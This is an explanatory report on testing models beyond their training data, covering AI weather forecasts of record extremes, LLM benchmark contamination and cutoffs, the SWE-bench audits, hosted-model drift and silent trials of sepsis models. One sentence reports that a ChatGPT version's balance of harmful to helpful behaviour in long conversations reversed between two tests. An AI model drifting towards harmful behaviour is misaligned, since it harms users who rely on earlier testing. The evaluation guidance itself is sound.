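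This evidence is weaker than the cyclone experiment because GraphCast was not retrained without the similar storms, as doing so would have cost too much. Another AI model, FuXi, got the timing and location right but forecast less than 33 mm five days ahead. Similar storms elsewhere in the training data therefore do not guarantee a good forecast. GraphCast itself did poorly on five storms of the same type that each brought more than 90 mm in 12 hours, near the upper limit for the whole hemisphere.

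The Dubai storm also shows why a tester should look at combinations of inputs. The humidity and the northward wind were both high for the area, though each had been that high before. They had never been that high together, and the combination carried far more moisture north than anything in the local record.

### Record heat, cold and wind

A model may do well or badly on a single storm by chance. Zhang and colleagues instead collected every local heat, cold and wind record set in 2020. For each point on a global grid and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed in ERA5 between 1979 and 2017. They counted any 2020 value beyond these limits as a record. Over land, excluding Antarctica, they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

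They compared three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the physics-based high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and FuXi had smaller temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the weather it describes), and all three AI models had smaller wind errors at nearly all lead times. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors than every AI model at almost all lead times. The gap was largest at short lead times and narrowed beyond five days. The same pattern appeared in 2018.

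The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the old record. A model that could never forecast above the old record would show a similar pattern, underestimating an event 1°C above it by at least 1°C and an event 4°C above it by at least 4°C. The AI models behaved as if they had a less strict limit of this kind. They forecast heat records as too cool and cold records as too warm, and they forecast too few records overall. The error of HRES stayed nearly constant for cold records and grew only mildly for heat and wind records.

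Record-breaking weather is so rare that errors in forecasting it barely affect the average score. The test covered 244,450 land points at 732 times, or about 179 million values, of which 0.09% were heat records. Even if the squared error on those records were ten times the average for other weather, the overall mean squared error would rise by less than 1%.

Choosing test cases by their outcome can reward exaggeration, because a program that forecast record heat every day would do well on a test made up only of record days. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted false alarms too, and HRES still did better than the AI models. They also compared HRES with GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, and HRES again had smaller errors.

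The choice of reference data is harder to settle. In the main comparison, the researchers judged the AI models against ERA5, and HRES against ECMWF's own estimate of current conditions. When they used ECMWF's estimate for both, with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, HRES still performed better. But Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, point out that ECMWF's estimate may favour HRES, just as ERA5 may favour models trained on it. Measurements from weather stations would be a more independent check.

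The test also provides less evidence than its 162,751 records suggest. One heatwave can break the record at thousands of neighbouring points, so the records come from far fewer independent heat events.

### Newer models on 178 cyclones

The AI models in that comparison each produce a single forecast. Developers often train such models to minimise squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes and smooths out peaks. Newer probabilistic models produce many different forecasts of the same weather, so they are less likely to smooth out peaks.

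In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on 178 tropical cyclones of at least hurricane strength, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. They compared the models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which also produces many forecasts. They scored location by how much probability each set of forecasts placed where the storm actually went.

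| AI model | Period | Storms compared | Share of storms on which it beat the physics-based ensemble on location |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGN | 2025 | 41 | About 90% |
| GenCast (operational version) | 2025 | 41 | 78% |
| GenCast | 2021–2023 | 106 | 68% |
| FourCastNet 3 | 2021–2023 | 106 | 58% |

The comparison leaves out 31 storms for which too few forecasts contained a recognisable cyclone. In 2025, the physics-based ensemble had the worst average location score in every storm category, including the strongest. In the earlier period, FourCastNet 3's forecasts got steadily worse as storms got stronger, while the physics-based ensemble's were worst for Category 2 storms.

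The AI models did less well on intensity. In 2025, both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds at short and medium lead times, while the average error of the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10%. The spread of the AI models' forecasts was also too narrow, so the actual wind fell outside their range too often. They did reproduce the relation between wind and pressure, with a rank correlation of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

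Results for storm location also depend on which models and storms are compared. Chalumeau and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, TCBench, in which a physics-based ensemble from the US beat the AI ensembles on track forecasts.

### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement disappears once it is clear what each model had not seen.

| Study | What was new to the model | Result |
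|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, all basins | Any strong tropical cyclone | Forecast storms far too weak |
| Sun and colleagues, one basin | Strong cyclones in that basin | Partial success |
| Sun and colleagues, Dubai | That much rain in that area | GraphCast close, FuXi too low |
| Zhang and colleagues | That heat, cold or wind at that place and time of year | Records underestimated; physics-based model better |
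| Chalumeau and colleagues | The individual storms, but not storms of that strength in general | Better locations, winds too weak |

The test on 178 cyclones covers rare events, most of which have precedents in the training data. Good location scores on this test are consistent with the cyclone experiment, in which even the version trained without strong cyclones forecast tracks well. Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's track, and those winds are not rare. However, all of these studies found at least some AI forecasts that underestimated cyclone intensity.

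The Dubai result is harder to reconcile with the study of records. Zhang and colleagues also defined records locally, so a record temperature in Siberia may have been ordinary somewhere else. If AI models could reliably apply what they learned in other regions, they should have done well on many of those records, but on average they underestimated them. Dubai was a single event that one of two models forecast well, so the study of records is better evidence of what to expect from other events. To help settle whether models can apply what they learned elsewhere, researchers could sort the records by whether the training data contain a similar event in another region, then compare the errors in the two groups. Rainfall would need a separate test, because Zhang and colleagues left it out.

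It remains unclear whether the newer probabilistic models can forecast record-breaking events. Zhang and colleagues expect these models to have similar difficulties because they train on the same data, but the team did not test this. Of the 73 studies that Messori and colleagues reviewed, only a handful dealt explicitly with record-breaking events, and almost all of those used single-forecast models. One exception examined a heatwave in northern China in June 2023. A probabilistic AI model scored better than ECMWF's ensemble, but both underestimated the heat in the northeast.

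### Stress tests without retraining

A hospital that buys a model usually can't retrain it, and even a developer may not be able to afford retraining. They can instead stress-test the finished model by running it on unusually difficult or altered cases.

The easiest kind of test picks out rare cases from data the model has not seen. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) re-examined Pangu-Weather on cyclone tracks from 2020 to 2024. The model did better than the physics-based models overall but worse on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The results could show this weakness only after someone thought to treat sudden turns as a separate category.

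Another kind of test alters real inputs. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) took the storm behind the 2017 emergency at Oroville Dam in California and changed its starting conditions to resemble those of a future climate. Because there were no observations of this altered storm, the researchers used a physics-based simulation as the reference. Two of the AI models, AFNO and SFNO, lost nearly all of the difference between the future and present storms within 24 hours. This suggests that they were returning to the kind of weather they had been trained on. The test depends on the accuracy of the simulation, however, because an error in it would make a correct AI model look wrong.

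A tester can also construct extreme cases. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the weather conditions before Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, so that the simulated storm turned west towards the US coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. They found these changes step by step, using a weather model that lets a program calculate how each change in the starting conditions affects the outcome. The resulting storm had a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes. Before using such a storm as a test case, a tester should check that it is plausible with a different physics-based model, since the storm might result from an error in the model that produced it.

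The same approach works outside weather forecasting. A tester could blur an X-ray, swap the marker at its edge, or raise the unemployment rate in a set of loan applications. Blurring the X-ray doesn't change the correct answer as long as a radiologist can still read the image. A higher unemployment rate should lead to more defaults, so a model that predicts fewer has a problem that needs explaining, even though nobody knows exactly how many more to expect.

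### When the data do not determine which model is right

Stress tests can also separate models that an ordinary test scores as equal. Suppose a city uses heat and humidity, each on a scale from 0 to 10, to predict how many more ambulance calls than usual it will get. In all of its records, the two values were the same, and the number of extra calls was equal to both. Then any model of this form fits the records perfectly:

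extra calls = w × heat + (1 − w) × humidity

With w = 1 the model uses only heat, and with w = 0 it uses only humidity. Neither version makes errors on the training data or on a test set drawn from the same records. On a hot, dry day with heat at 10 and humidity at 0, the first predicts 10 extra calls and the second predicts none. More records of the same kind would not show which is right, so the city needs data from days when heat and humidity differed, or medical knowledge about which of them makes people ill.

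D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. Even the random numbers used to start training can cause these differences. The developer then picks one of these models without knowing that there were others to choose from.

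In the cyclone evaluation, two models with nearly equal global scores behaved differently around storms. Chalumeau and colleagues compared GenCast and FourCastNet 3, both trained only on ERA5, using a score that combines seven weather variables. GenCast's error was only about 1% lower over the whole globe, but roughly 3–5% lower in the regions around cyclones for most of the first nine days. However, GenCast underestimated peak winds by more than FourCastNet 3 did for about the first six days. A user could not have chosen a model for storm warnings from the global score, and the right choice depends on whether the user cares more about the overall pattern or the strongest winds. The two models also differ in design and training method, so this is not a pure case of underspecification.

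A developer can check for underspecification by training several copies of a model that differ only in their random starting point and running the same stress tests on each. If the copies have similar ordinary scores but their stress-test results vary widely, the training data do not determine that behaviour. The developer can then collect data that distinguish the copies, or choose between them by their stress-test results, keeping some stress cases back for a final check.

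Agreement between copies is weaker evidence, because they can all be wrong in the same way. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, all five copies trained without strong cyclones predicted that Hurricane Lee would weaken at first. Zhang and colleagues found that even AI models from different developers tended to err on the same record-breaking events, possibly because they had trained on the same data. A second AI model may therefore be a poor check on the first, which is one reason Zhang and colleagues recommend continuing to run physics-based models alongside AI models.

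## Testing a model whose training data cannot be inspected

The tests described so far assume that the tester knows which cases went into training. Companies that buy a model often cannot find out. Vendors of medical or financial models may treat their data as a trade secret, and many developers of large language models (LLMs) do not publish theirs either. Publication would only partly help, because LLMs, which answer questions and write prose or code, learn from more text than anyone can read. For *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues had to index nearly four trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) to search the training sets of several openly documented models.

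A buyer who cannot inspect a model's training data can still test its outputs, as hospitals have done with proprietary sepsis models. But an LLM's training data may include the test questions, and the vendor may change the model after the test.

### Contamination and how to detect it

Contamination is a form of leakage in which the training data includes test questions or close copies of them. It mostly affects benchmarks, the published question sets that developers use to compare models, because text collected from the web may include the questions and their answers.

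One check looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that appear in both the test and the training text. With n set to 10, it would flag any training page that shares ten words in a row with a test question. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) report in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* that developers commonly remove training text that overlaps too much with a benchmark. A buyer without the training data cannot run this check, and it misses questions that have been reworded, translated or given new numbers. Automated filters can miss even near-identical text. In a collection that its developers had already filtered for duplicates, Cheng and colleagues found two documents that differed only in their spacing.

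A newly written parallel test does not require access to the training data. Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI wrote one, GSM1k, for GSM8k, a public set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems from 2021. They showed human writers three GSM8k problems at a time and asked them to write new ones of similar difficulty without help from any language model. Other workers then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded problems where the two answers differed. After this and later checks, 1,205 of the 2,108 problems remained.

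The comparison is fair only if the two sets are equally hard. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem among five were right 21.83% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8k problems, so the GSM1k problems may have been slightly easier. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, and so before GSM8k existed, also did about equally well on both sets.

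Some models had accuracy up to 8% lower on GSM1k, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on it. The leading models of mid-2024, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

A lower score on the new set does not prove contamination. The researchers estimated how readily each model would generate the text of GSM8k, and this correlated only modestly (0.36) with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd, one of the models with the largest drops, was not especially likely to generate that text. Developers can also inflate a benchmark score by training on similar problems or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best. A contaminated model may also show no drop. The Llemma models' published training data contained a few GSM8k problems, yet these models did about as well on the new set as on GSM8k.

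A tester can check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on dated questions from before and after its training cutoff, when the developer stopped collecting training data. If a model scores 80% on the earlier questions and 65% on the later ones, the later questions may simply be harder, so the tester also runs an older model whose cutoff precedes both sets. If the older model scores 60% and 55%, greater difficulty probably explains about 5 points of the 15-point drop, and contamination could explain the other 10. The method can miss contamination if the later questions are recycled from older ones, because the model may have seen both sets. It also requires a reliable cutoff date.

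### Knowledge cutoffs

Developers often state a single cutoff date for a model. Cheng and colleagues distinguish this date from the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that the model has learned best. The effective cutoff can differ between sources, and therefore between subjects. In their example, someone asks a model for tax advice. The model's stated cutoff is 2023, but its knowledge of the tax code dates from 2022.

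To estimate effective cutoffs, the researchers measured perplexity, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive token of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

"Dated Data: Tracing Knowledge Cutoffs in Large Language Models" estimates a model's effective cutoff by measuring its perplexity on monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023, and finding the month with the lowest average. For models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, that month was March 2020. Another model, RedPajama, had an effective cutoff in mid-2019, even though its training data included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023.

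This happened because RedPajama's training data also contained many older copies of the articles. Much of its text came from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages whose new releases include a lot of old material. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data were versions from before 2023. Filters for duplicates missed many of these because the copies differed slightly. The developers of another model, FalconRW, excluded Wikipedia's website, but their data still contained Wikipedia text that other sites had copied.

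A buyer may not be able to get token probabilities from a vendor, but can ask the model about facts that changed on known dates. An accountancy firm could switch off web search, ask for 50 current tax rates and allowances, and note which year's figures the answers match. If most match the rules from two years before the stated cutoff, the firm should supply the current rules with each question. It would need to repeat the test for employment law, which may have a different effective cutoff. Leaving web search on does not remove the problem, because a model may not recognise that a question depends on the date (*LLMLagBench*, 2025).

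### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

A benchmark can have faulty scoring as well as contaminated questions. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had both. It contains 500 tasks from 12 public software projects. For each task, the model gets a description of a problem and the project's code from before the fix. The model then changes the code and succeeds if the new code passes hidden tests, including those written for the original fix. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after experts had removed faulty tasks from an earlier version.

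In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which raised the question of whether the remaining failures were due to the models. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task.

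The audit found that 59.4% of these tasks were faulty. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required a detail that the description did not mention. One test looked for a function called get_annotation, so a correct solution that used a different name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had not requested. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

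These percentages amount to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other task and failed all 82 would score 83.6%, not much above the best reported score. The benchmark therefore had little room left to distinguish good models from better ones. The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient.

In a separate check for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each task over 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out anything they had memorised. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the description for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its identification number. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, another model checked the strongest cases for leaks. The audit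 is good evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not include an estimate of how many points this added to their scores.

Here, unreasonably strict tests lowered the scores of models that program well, while contamination raised the scores of models that had seen the answers. A contaminated model can also pass a faulty test that an equally capable, uncontaminated model would fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly request. In its written reasoning, the model recalled roughly which release of the software had introduced that parameter. Rewriting the tests would correct the scoring, but only new tasks would deal with the contamination.

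OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. It retracted the recommendation in July 2026 because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then reviewed them, and a group of engineers reviewed them separately.

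| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 | 731 (public part) |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks judged faulty | 82 (16.4% of all tasks) | 200 by the agents (27.4%), 249 by the engineers (34.1%) |
| Best score before the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Contamination | All three models reproduced some fixes or task text | Some cases, but no complete fix |

Some SWE-Bench Pro tests were too strict, which lowers scores, but others let incomplete fixes pass, which raises them. A buyer therefore cannot correct a published score just by adding points for the faulty tasks.

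OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them. But it published examples that others can check, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, also labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Building a private test from recent cases

A buyer can avoid most of these problems by building a test from its own unpublished cases. For example, a housing association that wants an LLM to sort tenants' repair requests into urgent and routine could test it on a random sample of 400 requests that arrived after the model's release. If anyone can download the model, those requests cannot have been in its training data. *LLMLagBench* warns that the release date is a less reliable cutoff for training data when a model is available only through a vendor's API, the interface that connects customers' software to the model. Repair requests that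 have never left the association's own systems are therefore safest.

Two staff members should label each request without seeing the model's answer, and a third should settle disagreements. GSM1k could exclude problems on which people disagreed, because an arithmetic problem should have one right answer. If the housing association excluded requests on which staff disagreed, it would lose the hardest ones and make the model look better than it is. Gas leaks may be too rare to appear in the sample, so staff should add past examples and report the results on these separately.

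The SWE-bench audits are a reason to test the scoring too. Before running the model, staff can give the scoring program correct answers in several wordings and some plausible wrong ones. The program needs fixing if, for example, it rejects "This is urgent" because it accepts only the word "urgent".

The association should run the test with the same product, instructions and settings that its staff will use. It should save every answer with the date and the model's full name.

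Testing a hosted model means sending the questions to the vendor. The association should remove tenants' details, check whether the contract lets the vendor train on what customers send, and keep the correct labels to itself. It can also hold back 100 requests for a later check, much as Zhang and colleagues kept some finished problems out of GSM1k in case the others leaked. OpenAI recommends protecting test files with passwords and adding canary strings, which are unique markers that help developers find a test and exclude it from training, but only if they look for them.

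A sample of recent requests also has gaps. One drawn in summer will contain no requests about frozen pipes, so the association will need to add requests from past winters or write some.

### Changes to a hosted model after testing

A vendor can change a hosted model, the instructions that accompany it or the software that runs it, sometimes without changing the model's name. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of two models behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. On questions that required combining several facts, GPT-4 improved and GPT-3.5 got worse. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT over the same year and also found mixed changes. ChatGPT's score on a reading test fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20%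 in April, and its score on recognising emotions rose in July and fell again by September.

These results contributed to a dispute over whether ChatGPT had become worse or had only changed its behaviour. The 51% score on prime numbers could support the first view, since guessing would score about the same if half the numbers were prime. But a model can also score badly because it has stopped following an instruction, such as to work through the problem step by step. Chen and colleagues found evidence that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions, and that this was a common factor in many of the changes. Both models also made more formatting mistakes when they wrote code. If a scoring program rejects correct code because of extra characters around it, the score falls even if the model programs as well as before.

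A tester can separate the two explanations by removing the extra formatting, rewording the instructions and scoring the model again. If the score recovers, the model still has the ability, but the product has still stopped working for a buyer whose software relied on the old behaviour.

Models have continued to change under fixed names. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

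Answers can also get worse when the model stays the same. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces weeks of complaints about Claude models to three faults in the system that runs them. From 5 August 2025, the system sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 25 August, a configuration error on one type of chip sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. A change deployed around the same time triggered a compiler fault that could exclude the most probable next token.

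The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how the system balanced its load sent more requests to the wrong servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were affected. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. Even a small error rate reaches many people who send many requests. At a constant, independent 0.8% per request, a user has a 30% chance of at least one error after about 45 requests:

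1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30

The actual rate varied, and follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users fared much worse than others. The rate also depended on the route, with fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google Cloud going to the wrong server.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The company also acknowledged relying too heavily on noisy evaluations. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests and cuts accuracy on them from 80% to 40%, overall accuracy falls by about 0.3 percentage points. A 500-question test, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points, would not reliably detect that drop. User reports were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive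 evaluations and run them continuously on the systems that serve customers.

A similar episode followed in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes it to three changes to the company's products:

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | Faster but less capable answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Forgetful and repetitive answers |
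| 16 to 20 April | An instruction to keep answers short | Worse code |

The company's evaluations again failed to reproduce the problem at first. It had tested the instruction for several weeks before release and seen no decline. Only a broader set of evaluations, run later, showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of Claude Code from the public. It also reports that a user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing code straight away. The API was unaffected, so a buyer who tested the model only through the API would have missed the problems its programmers were having with Claude Code.

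Vendors' notices are often too vague to replace a buyer's own tests. Before the 2025 postmortem, Anthropic's status page said that the Sonnet 4 fault had affected "a small percentage" of requests (Willison, 2025). OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), as it stood minutes after it appeared on 27 October 2026, listed three affected services but gave no cause and did not make clear whether answers had become worse or only slower.

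Buyers can ask for a dated version that the vendor promises not to alter, but this would not protect them from faults in the serving system, so they also need to rerun the private test and compare the answers case by case. Some answers will differ even if nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Chen and colleagues found the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again.

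At the 7% rate, 28 of the housing association's 400 answers would change between two runs of an unchanged model, with about as many going from wrong to right as from right to wrong. Suppose instead that 20 become wrong and 8 become right. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time, so the association should investigate. If the model started at 85%, its accuracy has fallen by 3 points, which is within the 3.5-point margin of error of a single score. The association could therefore miss the decline if it compared only the two totals.

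Even this comparison would probably miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests, or about three of the 400. Staff therefore need an easy way to report strange answers, since users' complaints led Anthropic to investigate in both 2025 and 2026.

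## Running the model at the site before anyone acts on it

In a silent trial, the model runs on live cases with its output hidden, and testers later compare that output with what happened. This can show whether the model will get its inputs in time on a working day and how many alerts staff will have to answer. A private test can show neither, because it uses cases already collected.

Hospitals run silent trials in very different ways. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites a 2026 review that found inconsistent terms and reporting, and no formal guidance. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that Project CANAIRI, a research collaboration, is developing guidance and that its leader wants silent trials to be mandatory.

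The sepsis model sold by Epic Systems, a US supplier of electronic health records, shows what such a trial has to measure. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and the software alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. Epic released version 1 in 2018 and version 2 in 2022. In August 2025 it reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used version 2, while more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

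### Why version 1 did worse than Epic reported

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for version 1 of its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 0.63, based on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases.

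About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. A PPV is easier to picture as a number of false alerts for each correct one:

false alerts per correct alert = (1 − PPV) / PPV

At 12%, staff would check about seven patients without sepsis for each one with it.

Part of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the labels. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently.

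Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. An antibiotic order is a strong sign of infection only because a doctor already suspects one, so a score that rises after the order can improve the AUROC without telling anyone anything new. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which version 1's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began.

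Alerts also came late in practice. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

A hospital could have found this out by running version 1 of Epic's sepsis model for a few months without showing clinicians its scores, then checking them against the hospital's own definition of sepsis and ignoring every score that came after a doctor had acted. It could not have learned this from Epic's published AUROC.

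### Checking that live inputs arrive

The trial should use the finished model with its settings locked, since any change during the trial would mix the results of two models. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends using the trial to check whether the data are available, how much is missing, how long the model takes to respond and how often it raises an alert.

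Such a trial can uncover a complete failure. *The silent trial* (Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that detects obstructed kidneys in infants. Its AUROC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial. The team found that the infants' ages, the side of the obstructed kidney and the format of the images had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUROC was 0.85 to 0.91 on two further sets of silent-trial data. Because clinicians had not seen the output, the failure did not affect any infant's care.

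Google's screening system for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, was accurate in the laboratory but had practical problems in Thai clinics. Beede and colleagues (2020) describe how poor lighting led to photographs that the system could not grade, and how slow internet connections delayed results. A test on stored photographs would miss both problems. A tester can detect them by counting every patient who came to be screened, including those for whom the system returned no result.

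Version 2 of the Epic model has a similar gap, because its scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour if the laboratory has not yet returned a blood count. Epic advises evaluators to disregard those scores. In their 2026 study of 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count. This removed 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

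Excluding these patients makes sense for judging the scores, but a hospital also wants to know how many of its sepsis patients the model will catch. Each site's 60% sensitivity applies only to the remaining cases. If the excluded patients count as missed, since the model could not have given a usable warning, sensitivity falls to about 54% at Emory, 51% in Oregon, 48% at MetroHealth and 42% at Michigan. The PPV would hardly change, because these patients produced no usable alert before their sepsis began. A hospital with a slow laboratory might gain more by speeding up blood counts than by adjusting the model.

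### Defining the outcome before anyone sees the scores

Dutta and colleagues ran one of the most detailed silent trials of version 2, at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in the north-eastern US. They trained the model locally on about 250,000 visits from early 2023, then ran it unchanged from March to August 2024. The system recorded the scores but did not show them to clinicians. The analysis covered 198,494 visits, two-thirds of which were emergency visits that ended without admission.

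The researchers scored the model against three established definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3, which is common in research, combines suspected infection with worsening organ function, and the model was trained on it. SEP-1 is used to officially report hospital quality in the US. The Adult Sepsis Event, a public health definition, requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction.

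| Definition | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | PPV at a balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |

The same scores have the highest AUROC under SEP-1 and the highest PPV under Sepsis-3, partly because Sepsis-3 counts more patients as cases. A hospital should therefore write down what counts as a case and when the case begins before it sees any results. Otherwise it could pick the definition that makes the model look better. Someone should then check the computed labels against patient records, as Dutta and colleagues did for a random sample of 35.

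The plan should also name the clinical actions after which a warning no longer counts. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when Dutta and colleagues kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues found a drop of only 0.01 to 0.03 when they counted only warnings that came before the earliest of all three orders. Version 2 therefore seems to depend less on doctors' suspicions than version 1 did, but the lactate result is a reason for each hospital to repeat the check.

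### Choosing a local threshold and estimating the workload

A score of 30 does not mean a 30% risk of sepsis, and it does not mean the same thing at every hospital. Wong and colleagues had to use very different thresholds to catch 60% of the cases at each site:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
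| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| False alerts per correct alert | 6.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. Emory would have sent more alerts than it needed to catch 60% of its own cases if it had used Michigan's threshold of 14. All four sites had tuned the model on local records, so tuning does not remove the need for a local threshold.

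The model did better where more of the sepsis began in the emergency department, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it starts later in a hospital stay. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier study of nine hospitals, in which version 1 did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. At Mass General Brigham, version 2's AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital may therefore need different thresholds for different departments, or may decide to use the model in only some of them.

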